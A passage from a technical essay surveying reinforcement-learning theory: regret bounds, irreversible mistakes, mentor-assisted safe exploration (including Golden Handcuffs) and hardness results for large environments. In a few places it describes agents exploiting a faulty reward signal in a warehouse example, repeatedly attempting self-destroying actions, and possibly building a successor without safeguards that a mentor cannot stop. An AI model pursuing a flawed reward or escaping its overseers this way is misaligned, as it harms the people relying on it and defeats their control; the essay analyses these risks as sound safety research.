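summed over the suboptimal state-action pairs, plus two further terms. They also show that no algorithm with reliably low regret can avoid a sum of this kind, although their lower bound has H² in place of H³. Between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² steps, log T grows by a factor of 1.2 and √T by a factor of 10.

One of the further terms hardly depends on the gaps. It is of order H⁴S²A, or 500 million in the running example before logarithms, so logarithmic regret doesn't mean low regret early on. The other term depends on the smallest gap in the environment and reflects a weakness of optimism, which can make an agent explore far more than it needs to. Simchowitz and Jamieson construct an environment with two actions per state where one state has a tiny gap ε and every other gap is at least 1/2. The sum of the inverse gaps is of order S + 1/ε, but the optimistic algorithms known at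 the time have regret of order S/ε. For S = 100 and ε = 0.0001, leaving out constants and logarithms, the sum is about 10,000 and the regret is a million.

### How an optimistic agent behaves

An optimistic agent tries every action that it cannot yet rule out, and ruling one out takes a lot of evidence. With the simple bonus in the running example, an action that loses half of the highest possible return can remain a candidate for about 225,000 tries. The agent treats its ignorance about an action the same way whether the action is harmless or dangerous.

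An optimistic agent also searches systematically for errors in its reward function. In the warehouse, a robot that always takes the action with the higher estimate may never visit the corner with the faulty scanner. An optimistic robot tries the corner in its second episode and finds the higher proxy reward there, so its better exploration lowers its true reward.

Low average regret does not limit any single loss. A total regret of 7 million over 10¹⁰ steps could come from an agent that lost everything in 700,000 out of a billion episodes. The theorem also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If one mistake can lose a million times as much as an ordinary step can earn, the designers have to rescale the rewards, and the bound grows by a factor of about a million, from 0.0007 to about 700 ordinary rewards per step.

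A bound on expected regret also doesn't limit how bad an unlucky run can be. An expected regret of 100 can include a 1% chance of a regret of 10,000. High-probability bounds help, but one that holds with 95% probability doesn't limit regret in the worst 5% of runs. Khodadadian and Moharrami cite results on bandits, which are problems with a single state, showing that algorithms tuned for the lowest expected regret can have an extremely heavy tail of large losses. An agent that explores as little as possible can dismiss the best action after a few unlucky tries and then rarely try it again.

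A theorem for a version of UCBVI with larger bonuses bounds the probability that regret exceeds x, for a range of x. The bonus contains K^α instead of the usual log K, where K is the number of episodes and α is chosen between 0 and 1. The theorem requires every suboptimal action to have a gap above some positive minimum. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the horizon, the probability of regret above x falls at least as fast as e^(−x²/K), starting from a baseline that depends on the environment. Once x reaches about K^((1+α)/2), the bound levels off at e^(−K^α). With a million episodes and α = 0.5, this happens at a regret of about 32,000 and a probability of e^(−1000). The larger bonuses make disastrous runs less likely but add exploration to ordinary runs, and the bound on expected regret grows with K^α, which is 1,000 here, instead of log K, which is about 14.

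Most deployed deep reinforcement learning explores by randomizing actions rather than by optimism. A deep Q-network typically takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value, a rule called ε-greedy. Methods that train a policy directly usually sample actions from that policy. Azar and colleagues call ε-greedy "dithering" and note that such undirected exploration can take exponentially long to learn. For example, suppose a corridor has 20 states with two actions each. One action leads onwards, the other ends the episode, and the only reward is at the far end. An agent that chooses at random reaches the reward about once in a million episodes. If trying an action once reveals what it does, an optimistic agent needs at most 40 failed episodes, because each failed episode must include one of the 40 state-action pairs for the first time.

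Posterior sampling uses randomness to direct exploration. Before each episode, the agent draws one plausible environment at random and follows the best policy for it. Azar and colleagues describe this method as a practical competitor to optimism. Both approaches require the agent to track its uncertainty, which is hard when it almost never sees exactly the same state twice.

The regret bounds for optimistic agents and the prediction that such agents will test everything therefore do not apply to an ordinary deep Q-network. Such a network may never find a flaw in its reward that takes a long sequence of unusual actions to reach, but it keeps taking actions it has already learned are bad. With five actions and ε fixed at 0.01, it still has a 0.2% chance of choosing each bad action at every step.

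## Irreversible mistakes and asking for help

Optimistic agents and agents that explore at random both learn what an action does by taking it, so neither can learn safely when some actions have irreversible consequences. In the simplest case, an agent has two untried actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other leads to a state that gives no reward, and the agent can never leave either state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

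Suppose the left action leads to Heaven in one environment, and the right action does in its mirror image. Let p be the probability that the agent goes left, which is the same in both environments because the agent must choose before it has seen any difference between them. A wrong choice loses T in reward over T steps, so the expected regret is (1 − p)T where left is correct and pT where right is correct. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. No algorithm can therefore guarantee expected regret below T/2, which is half the maximum reward. Tossing a fair coin gives exactly T/2 in both environments.

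Waiting doesn't help. In the two-state world without resets, suppose B gives a reward of either 2 or 0 per step. The agent gets a reward of 1 per step while it stays in A, and it can learn B's reward only by moving there permanently. If it moves on step τ, its regret is τ − 1 when B's reward is 2 and T − τ + 1 when B's reward is 0, which again add up to T. If it never moves, its regret is T − 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. Whatever the agent does, its expected regret is at least T/2 − 1 in one of the two cases.

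Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar example with one safe action and one trap, and concludes that an agent needs some prior knowledge of its environment. People have this knowledge for any task they can already do, but getting it into the algorithm is difficult.

### What the standard assumptions excuse

The regret bounds for optimistic agents avoid the problem by assumption. UCBVI assumes that the environment resets after each episode. With ten-step episodes, a wrong choice in Heaven or Hell adds 10 to the regret once, and the agent chooses correctly from the second episode on. With resets, an agent can recover from any number of fatal mistakes, provided that it gets a fresh copy of the world after each one, as it does when training in a simulator. Kosoy's counterexamples are surgery and controlling a spaceship, where a simulation may not reflect all the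 details of the physical world.

UCRL2 needs no resets, but it assumes that every state is reachable from every other, so every mistake is temporary. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an algorithm that relies on this assumption may destroy itself when a mistake is irreversible, whereas one designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has a different shape.

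Other bounds, such as the one from He and colleagues, measure regret only from the agent's present state, so they don't count the lasting loss from having entered a trap. All actions in Hell have the same value, so the agent counts as optimal once it is there. Kosoy observes that, for sufficiently general classes of environments, algorithms with sublinear regret in this sense eventually enter every trap they encounter.

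### Why asymptotically optimal agents try everything

Doing as well as possible from the present state sounds like a modest demand, but Cohen and colleagues show that it can be dangerous in itself. They allow any environment whose probabilities a program can compute, without resets and without the Markov property. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

V⋆(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 with probability 1,

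where h_t is the history up to step t and values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. (The weak version requires this only of the long-run average.) Their theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value does not approach 1, the value of near-maximal reward forever.

Under these conditions, the agent has to try every computable policy. If a situation recurs infinitely often and a program can recognise it, then with probability 1 the agent will infinitely often follow each of these policies from that situation for any given number of steps.

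To see why, suppose the agent keeps finding itself on a roof and never jumps. There is another computable environment that is identical to the real one until the first jump, after which it pays the maximum reward forever. An agent that never jumps sees the same things in both environments, so it doesn't jump in the second one either. But there the best policy is worth 1 every time the agent stands on the roof, and the agent's own policy is worth less by a fixed margin. The gap never closes, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal. If it jumps five times and then stops, the same argument works with an environment that pays out on the sixth jump. (One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't test it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something.)

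If the agent keeps reaching situations in which some short sequence of actions would destroy it with a probability of at least 1%, it will carry out that sequence again and again. Its chance of surviving 1,000 separate attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000. So destruction, like any other event, either happens or becomes inaccessible, which means that recognisable opportunities to cause it stop coming up. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities "incapacitated", and argue that a capable agent in the real world always has some means of destroying itself, as a person with a pen does.

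That label is an interpretation, not part of the theorem. Destruction also becomes inaccessible if someone fences off the roof, and the agent may have lost nothing else. The theorem gives no time scale, so the fatal attempt could be billions of steps away. The theorem also applies only to agents with a guarantee in every computable environment.

An agent that simply maximises expected reward under its prior has no such guarantee and may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to that time never coming. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action at the start has an expected value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give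 a reward. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying. Such caution can help an agent avoid traps, but the same rule can lead an agent with a different prior into one.

### Delegating to a mentor

An agent can solve Heaven or Hell by asking for help once, if its mentor knows the right action. The mentor takes the first step in the agent's place, and the regret is zero. In an environment with many states, it is harder to decide when to ask and when to stop asking.

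Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis specifies how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. The sets of states and actions are also finite. The mentor must never take an action that lowers the best long-run value still attainable, and in every state it must take a long-run optimal action with at least some small probability.

The agent explores by posterior sampling, drawing a new hypothesis from its list at fixed intervals. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the mentor never does anything unsafe. If not, the agent delegates the step to the mentor, whose choice helps it narrow down the hypotheses. It drops any hypothesis whose probability becomes too small.

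Over an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, this agent has regret of order (1−γ)^(−3/4) and delegates on the order of (1−γ)^(−1/4) times. For a horizon of 10⁸ steps, that gives a regret of a million and 100 delegations, before factors that depend on the problem. With 100 hypotheses, five actions and a mentor who takes the best action 10% of the time, those factors multiply the regret bound by at least 2,900, even without the theorem's unspecified constant. The bound then rules out nothing until the horizon exceeds about 70 trillion steps.

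Kosoy's theorem compares the agent with the optimal policy, so the agent can learn to outperform its mentor, which it couldn't do by always delegating. For example, where no action is dangerous, a mentor who chooses among five actions at random meets both conditions but may earn far less than the optimal policy.

Cohen and colleagues also use a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, is designed to cope with any computable environment, and it is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers. In a small simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. However, the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Plaut and colleagues class it among results that measure regret from the agent's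 present state.

### Surviving every step

An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe at each step falls short by very little per step on average, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore measure performance by the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and total regret, not just its average per step, must go to zero as the number of steps T grows. The agent never observes these chances and learns only by asking the mentor what to do.

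The agent may never see the same situation twice, so it has to apply the mentor's answers to similar situations. The paper represents each situation as a point in n-dimensional space and assumes "local generalization", which means that if the agent is at x and takes the action the mentor chose at x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's at x by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

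If the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps T, any algorithm's regret approaches 1 in the worst case, even with a mentor who is certain to avoid catastrophe. The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by querying in one. With L = 1 and 10,000 sections, the wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But 1,000 queries leave at least 9,000 sections where the agent must guess. If it guesses wrongly in half of those, its chance of surviving a million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

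An agent can avoid catastrophe if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. It is sufficient for the class to have finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that sees the correct answer every time. Finite VC dimension, which limits how many different patterns of choices the policies can produce, is also sufficient if the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region.

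The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies. At random intervals it asks the mentor and shifts weight towards the candidates that agree, which limits the number of mistakes. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor gave the proposed answer, which limits how bad each mistake can be. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For n = 1 and a million steps, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 queries.

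### Earning reward without resets

An agent can easily avoid catastrophe if it never does anything useful. Plaut, Zhu and Russell ended their paper by asking whether an agent that gets only one attempt, in an MDP with irreversible actions, could keep both its regret and its queries sublinear in T. Plaut and colleagues showed in 2025 that it can, even with infinitely many states. They define regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and each takes its own actions. If the agent ends up in Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven, the agent's regret grows with every later step.

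The proof has three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem:

1. Start with an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action and sees the right answer after every step. Now show it the answer on only about k randomly chosen steps out of T. Its mistakes increase by a factor of about T/k.
2. Let the agent follow this algorithm only when the current state is within a threshold distance of an earlier queried state in which the mentor took the proposed action. Otherwise the agent asks the mentor and does the same. Each remaining mistake now adds at most L times the threshold to the risk of catastrophe.
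3. Run the same algorithm in the MDP. A mistake changes the probabilities of the next state by at most L times the threshold, and a worse state can cost at most 1 per step for the rest of the run. The regret in reward is therefore at most T + 1 times the regret in catastrophe risk.

Regret and the number of queries are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms and other factors. For n = 10 and T = 10⁶, k is about 530,000 and the threshold is about 0.28. The algorithm makes about T/k = 1.9 mistakes, each adding 0.28 to the risk, for a total of 0.53. Multiplying by T gives a regret of about 530,000. A smaller threshold would reduce the risk each mistake adds, but the agent would need more queries to cover the space, and it already needs about 1/0.28¹⁰, or 280,000, at this threshold.

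| Dimension n | Exponent | Value at T = 10⁶ | Steps needed to reach 1% of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 930,000 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The regret bound also contains a factor of log T, which is about 14 at a million steps, so for n = 10 the bound then exceeds the largest possible regret and guarantees nothing. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest that an initial dataset could reduce the number of queries. They also note that a 2012 bound by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent for infinite state spaces in which every error is recoverable. Irreversibility therefore doesn't seem to be what makes the exponent so bad.

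The agent never uses the reward signal, so a faulty one cannot affect its behavior. In the warehouse, a mentor who keeps moving parcels in A teaches the robot to do the same, and the guarantee holds under the true reward, whatever the scanner registers in the corner. Kosoy's theorem does not cover this mentor, because it requires one who sometimes takes the optimal long-run action, which under the scanner's reward is going to the corner.

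### Golden Handcuffs

Without the reward signal, an agent loses the chance to find a better policy than its mentor's. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) describes an agent that pursues reward most of the time but leaves unfamiliar situations to its mentors. It is a version of AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. The prior gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can describe.

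True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects familiar behaviour to keep producing them. It then has little to gain and a lot to lose from anything new, so it avoids unfamiliar actions, which is the opposite of optimistic exploration. With L = 999, a plan that would raise its value from 0.9 to 1 isn't worth trying if the agent assigns more than a 1 in 10,000 chance to the plan leading to a reward of −999 forever.

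The agent hands control to a mentor in two situations. One is when it predicts a value of −1 or lower for even its best plan. If it assigns probability q to receiving −L forever, that value is at most 1 − (L+1)q, so it always hands over control once q reaches 2/(L+1), which is 0.2% for L = 999. The expected number of such handovers over the agent's lifetime is finite.

The agent also hands control to a mentor at random so that it can learn from its mentors. At step t, it does this with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor keeps control for ln t / (6(1−γ)) steps. These handovers become rare only slowly. With γ = 0.99, the formulas imply that a mentor is in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, 26% after a billion and 4% after a trillion.

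Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor is of order T^(2/3+ε), for any ε above 0. Regret here is the number of steps, out of the first T, at which the agent's value falls short of the best mentor's by ε or more. The comparison leaves out mentors that the agent almost never samples. At a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1% of the total, but the constants depend heavily on L. The underlying bound limits the sum of squared shortfalls, and one of its terms is 6(L+1)²T^(2/3). With L = 999, that term alone is larger than T until about 2 × 10²⁰ steps, so the bound is uninformative before then, because the sum can never exceed T.

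This regret also compares the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current state. An agent already in Hell would satisfy the bound, because a mentor who took over there would get no reward either. Any guarantee against traps has to come from a separate safety theorem.

Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise an event E from the agent's history and latest action. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a fixed constant, then the agent never brings about E when following its own policy unless a mentor has already done so. This is because the prior includes an environment that behaves like the real one until E first happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. Until E happens, no data can count against this environment, and its probability stays above roughly 2^(−K(E)). If L is large enough, even this small probability makes the agent avoid E. In the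 warehouse, if no mentor ever enters the corner and a short program can recognise entering it, the robot stays out regardless of what the scanner would register.

This protection weakens once mentors have set a precedent. If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, the agent's own policy cannot cause any of the first 36 occurrences of E, but the theorem does not cover later ones. Protecting against more complicated events also weakens the regret bound, because each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required, which roughly quadruples the bound's largest terms. An event that takes 30 more bits to describe needs an L about a billion times larger.

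### Safe mentors, familiar situations and true models

No theorem here guarantees that the agent will be safer than its mentor. Suppose a mentor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. The mentor will almost certainly cause one within 10,000 steps, and an agent that behaves the same way has hardly any regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

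In one respect, the theorems require less of a mentor than ordinary supervision does, because the mentor has to act safely but does not have to recognise every danger. Cohen and colleagues observe that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions merely because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even if they wouldn't recognise it as dangerous. An overseer who vetoes the agent's actions would let that sequence through. But a mentor who takes over partway has to act safely in whatever situation the agent has created, which is harder than acting safely from the start.

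The agent must also recognize unfamiliar situations. The 2025 algorithm assumes that it can measure distances between states exactly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has built. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared only sizes would treat a dangerous case as familiar. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent doesn't need to measure distance, but it cannot tell good novelty from bad. If reaching superhuman performance would be a simple event that no mentor has ever brought about, the agent won't reach it either.

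Each guarantee also requires the truth to be among the possibilities the agent considers. Kosoy's list of hypotheses must include the correct environment and mentor. Otherwise, an action can pass the safety check under every hypothesis and still be a trap. The 2025 theorem needs no model of the environment, but the mentor's policy must belong to the class the agent knows. Ebtekar and Cohen meet the requirement by including every computable environment in the prior, so no computer can run their agent exactly. They hope that neural networks approximate the same kind of reasoning closely enough for a practical version, but the theorems don't cover such an approximation.

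The 2025 algorithm is computable but far from practical. It has to keep weights for a set of policies that approximates the whole class, and the general bound on the size of that set is (41T)^d for T steps and VC dimension d. For d = 10 and a million steps, the bound is about 10⁷⁶ policies.

Ebtekar and Cohen point out another gap in their guarantee. The agent might build a successor without handcuffs, and a mentor who then takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

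## Large environments: worst-case hardness and deep learning in practice

The regret bounds for optimistic agents grow with the number of states, so they are useless when that number is very large. A robot with 100 on-off sensors has 2¹⁰⁰ possible readings, or about 10³⁰. If each reading is a state and the robot has five actions and ten-step episodes, the minimax rate √(H²SAT) falls below the largest possible regret only after about 6 × 10³² steps. No algorithm can beat this rate in the worst case, so an agent can handle that many states only if the environment has further structure to exploit, as Jin, Wang and colleagues point out in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019).

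In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, the number of possible inputs doesn't matter much. The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, which is about 14 for a million candidates, because a labelled example can test every candidate at once. The blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* explains why a small logarithm isn't enough in reinforcement learning. Suppose the candidate policies are all the fixed sequences of 20 moves, each left or right. There are about a million, so the logarithm is again 14. But if only one sequence earns a reward, the agent has to try about half a million on average, because each failure rules out only one candidate.

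### Linear MDPs

Jin and colleagues assume that the environment is linear in a short list of known features. Each state-action pair has a vector φ(s, a) of d numbers, and at each step of the episode

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′) and r(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ,

where μ and θ are unknown and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. For example, suppose there are ten unknown lotteries over next states, and every action in every state amounts to a draw from one of them with known odds. However many states there are, the agent has to learn only what each of the ten lotteries is worth.

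In such an environment, the Q-function of every policy is linear in the features, so d weights describe it at each step of the episode. The algorithm plans as UCBVI does, but it fits these weights by regression instead of keeping a table. Its optimistic bonus is β/√m, where β is a constant and m is the effective number of observations in the direction of φ(s, a). In a table, m would be roughly the number of visits to (s, a), but with shared features, visits to similar pairs also count.

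Regret is of order √(d³H³T), up to logarithmic factors, and neither the regret nor the running time depends on the number of states. With d = 10 features and H = 10, the formula gives 100 million at 10¹⁰ steps, or 0.01 per step, even if the environment has 10³⁰ states. A table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair, so d is 500 for 100 states and five actions. The formula then gives 35 billion, which exceeds the largest possible regret, while the best tabular rate gives 22 million. The linear bound therefore helps only if a few features describe the environment.

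The features also have to describe the environment very accurately. If the true transition probabilities differ from a linear model by up to ζ, the regret bound gains a term of order ζdHT. With d = H = 10, an error of 1% makes this term as large as all the reward the agent could earn. An error of 0.01% adds 0.01 per step to the bound, however long the agent trains, so the theorem no longer guarantees a no-regret agent. A deep network also has to learn its features during training, whereas the theorem assumes they are given.

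### The decision-estimation coefficient

Researchers have found many other kinds of structure that make learning feasible, each with its own bound. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, propose one quantity to cover them all. The learner has a class of possible models, one of which is true, and a current guess M̄. It chooses a probability distribution p over decisions (whole policies, in reinforcement learning), and then an opponent chooses the true model M from the class. The decision-estimation coefficient is the value of this game:

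min over p of (max over M of E[regret of π under M − λ · D²(M(π), M̄(π))]),

where π is a decision drawn from p. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how differently the two models distribute what the learner observes, and λ sets how much regret a unit of information is worth. The coefficient is low if, whichever model is true, the learner either loses little or sees evidence that its guess is wrong.

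In an example with ten slot machines, the guess is that each gives a payout of 1 half the time, but one may actually pay slightly more often. A learner that picks at random plays the better machine only a tenth of the time, so it loses most of the difference and learns little from each play. For λ = 100, the opponent does best with a difference of 4.5 percentage points, which makes the value of the game about 0.02. For a large number of machines A, the value is close to A/(4λ), so it grows in proportion to A.

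Suppose a notice names the better machine, if there is one, and reading it uses up a turn. A learner that reads the notice once in 400 turns gives up a little reward to find out which machine, if any, is better. This brings the value down to at most 0.00125, regardless of the number of machines.

The coefficient also yields an algorithm. In each round the learner fits a model to all its data, solves the game with that model as its guess, and samples a decision from the solution. Its total regret is at most T times the coefficient plus λ times the accumulated estimation error. Leaving out the estimation error, the best choice of λ gives regret of order √(AT) for A slot machines without a notice. Foster and colleagues' lower bound has the same order.

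The bounds don't always match so closely. For linear MDPs, the lower bound is of order √(dT), while the best achievable rate is d√T. The upper bounds are generally tight only when the learner starts with a set of candidate models of the environment, and they require the true model to be in that set. When the learner knows only that Q⋆ is linear in d features, the coefficient gives a lower bound of order 2^d.

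### When only the optimal values are linear

That exponential bound is surprising, because an agent that knew the d weights of Q⋆ could act optimally everywhere. It seems natural to hope that a number of samples polynomial in d and H would pin the weights down. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, prove otherwise. Even with a simulator, any algorithm that reliably finds good actions needs at least

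min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H))

samples in the worst case, which is exponential in the number of features or in the length of the episode, whichever is smaller. (Ω hides constants.)

The proof relies on how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a high-dimensional space. In 4,000 dimensions, at most 4,000 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but about 37 trillion can be nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of at most 1/4 between any two. Weisz and colleagues give each action one of these directions as its features and point the weights of Q⋆ along one of them. The action with that direction is optimal in every state. Choosing it collects a reward and ends the search, while any new wrong action leads to another state with the same problem.

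Because a wrong action's features are almost perpendicular to the weights, its value depends only slightly on the secret direction. The planner can detect this dependence only in the random rewards at the last step. The dependence roughly halves with each extra step in the episode, even though the right action is still better by at least 1/4 at the start. With 40 steps, the planner must either take about 2⁴⁰ (a trillion) samples to detect it or try the trillions of actions one by one.

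The problem would be easy without the noise. Weisz and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier algorithm for environments with deterministic transitions and rewards. That algorithm makes at most d suboptimal choices over any number of episodes, because exact values give exact equations for the weights, and d independent equations are enough to solve for them.

The construction also needs an enormous number of actions. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) consider problems with deterministic transitions and only two or three actions, where both V⋆ and Q⋆ are linear in the features. A polynomial number of samples is enough here, but the known algorithms take exponential time to compute a policy from them. Kane and colleagues prove that no randomised algorithm can do this in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which would mean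 that every problem whose solutions are quick to check also has a fast randomised algorithm. Few computer scientists believe this.

The proof hides a logic puzzle in the environment. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and a solution sets every variable to true or false so that all the clauses hold. Each state of the MDP is one assignment of true or false to the variables, whether or not it solves the puzzle. The agent sees a clause that currently fails and chooses which of its three variables to flip. Since the clause holds in the solution, at least one of the three flips brings the agent closer to it, but the agent doesn't know which. It gets a large reward for reaching the solution and almost certainly nothing otherwise. An algorithm that could quickly find a good policy would therefore quickly solve the puzzle.

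Later work strengthened this result. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) derives a lower bound on computing time that is exponential in the feature dimension and the horizon, using a stronger assumption about how hard such puzzles are. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (Karimi, 2025) shows that, for two natural kinds of policy set, the problem stays hard even if the values of every policy in the set are linear. But efficient algorithms exist if the values of all policies are linear and the agent has a simulator.

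For general function classes, theorists often assume Bellman completeness, which requires that applying the Bellman equation to any function in the class gives a function in the class. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* calls this assumption strange because adding a single function to the class can make it false. Engineers routinely enlarge their networks without expecting the algorithm to stop working. Researchers don't yet know whether online learning requires such a strong assumption, even in environments where one well-chosen dataset could cover everything the policies do.

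### What deep reinforcement learning finds easy

These lower bounds describe the hardest environment in a class, and trained agents often do far better. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, set out to explain when and why. They start from the worst case for deterministic environments. With A actions and T now standing for the number of steps in an episode, some algorithm can solve any such environment in

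T⌈A^T/2⌉

steps, and no algorithm can do appreciably better in all of them. For A = 4 and T = 20, this is about 10¹³ steps. The worst case is an environment where a single sequence of actions earns a reward.

To compare theory with practice, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic MDPs from 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen games and 33 MiniGrid gridworlds. They enumerated every state of each MDP so that they could compute the optimal policy and the theoretical bounds exactly. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps. They then trained two standard deep learning agents for five million steps in each environment. One was a deep Q-network (DQN) and the other used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a policy directly.

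In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could act optimally by acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function, which means always choosing the action with the highest expected return if all later actions are random. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 environments (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

The two-state world with ten-step episodes also has this property. If the agent acts at random after its first step, going to B is worth 18 and staying in A is worth about 16, so B is correctly ranked higher even though a random agent wastes time in A. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, give a simple environment that lacks the property. A runner chooses between a ridge path and a forest path, and each path forks once. On the ridge, one branch earns 1 and the other drops into a chasm and earns 0. Both forest branches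 earn 3/4 on average. A random runner averages only 1/2 on the ridge, so the greedy choice is the forest, even though the best route is the ridge branch that earns 1.

Looking one step further ahead fixes the mistake, because the best branch on the ridge is worth 1. An environment is k-QVI-solvable if applying k − 1 steps of value iteration to the random policy's Q-function and then acting greedily gives an optimal policy. The two-state world needs k = 1 and the mountain race needs k = 2. In BRIDGE, very small values of k are nearly always enough.

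### GORP and the effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues turn this property into an algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which settles the agent's actions one at a time:

1. From the current step, it tries every possible sequence of k actions, m times each, and finishes each episode with random actions.
2. It averages the total reward for each sequence.
3. It fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step.

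This takes T²A^k·m steps in total. The effective horizon, h, is the smallest value of k + log_A(m) that gives GORP at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. (1/(1−γ) is also called the effective horizon, but it is a different quantity.) GORP therefore needs T²A^h steps, with h in the exponent instead of the full length of the episode.

Suppose again that there are four actions and 20 steps, with one correct action at each step. If the agent gets a reward only for a perfect sequence, h is about 20, and GORP does no better than exhaustive search. If its reward is the number of correct actions before its first mistake, trying each action once is enough to identify the correct one, so h is 1 and GORP needs 1,600 steps instead of 10¹³. This is true even if the whole reward arrives at the end of the episode, because the random rollouts run until then.

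Real games fall in between. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million steps. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so even this tighter bound is more than 100 times too high.

Across BRIDGE, Laidlaw and colleagues compared several bounds with the number of steps the deep learning agents actually took. In each cell below, the first figure is for PPO and the second for DQN. The rank correlation and median error cover the environments the agent solved. The last column gives the accuracy of using the bound to predict whether the agent would find an optimal policy.

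| Bound | Rank correlation | Median error (factor) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 / 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰ / 6 × 10¹⁰ | 63% / 76% |
| Time for a random agent to try everything | 0.35 / 0.27 | 6 million / 4 million | 72% / 85% |
| Optimistic exploration (SAT) | 0.26 / 0.31 | 20 / 31 | 67% / 77% |
| Planning window, ignoring later rewards | 0.69 / 0.58 | 110,000 / 80,000 | 75% / 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 / 0.74 | 31 / 67 | 86% / 86% |

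The bound for optimistic exploration is closest in absolute size but is a poor guide to which environments are harder. The effective horizon predicts the difficulty ranking about as well as one deep learning agent's results predict the ranking for the other. The correlation between the two agents' results is 0.77.

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. DQN solved 117 of the 155 environments, so always predicting success would be right 75% of the time, and each figure uses the threshold that worked best in hindsight. The results for reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing the optimal policy, are mixed. Over 77 modified gridworlds, the effective horizon's predictions of how much shaping would help correlated with the actual change at 0.48 for PPO but only 0.35 for DQN. The planning window did better for DQN, at 0.70.

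### Random environments and language models

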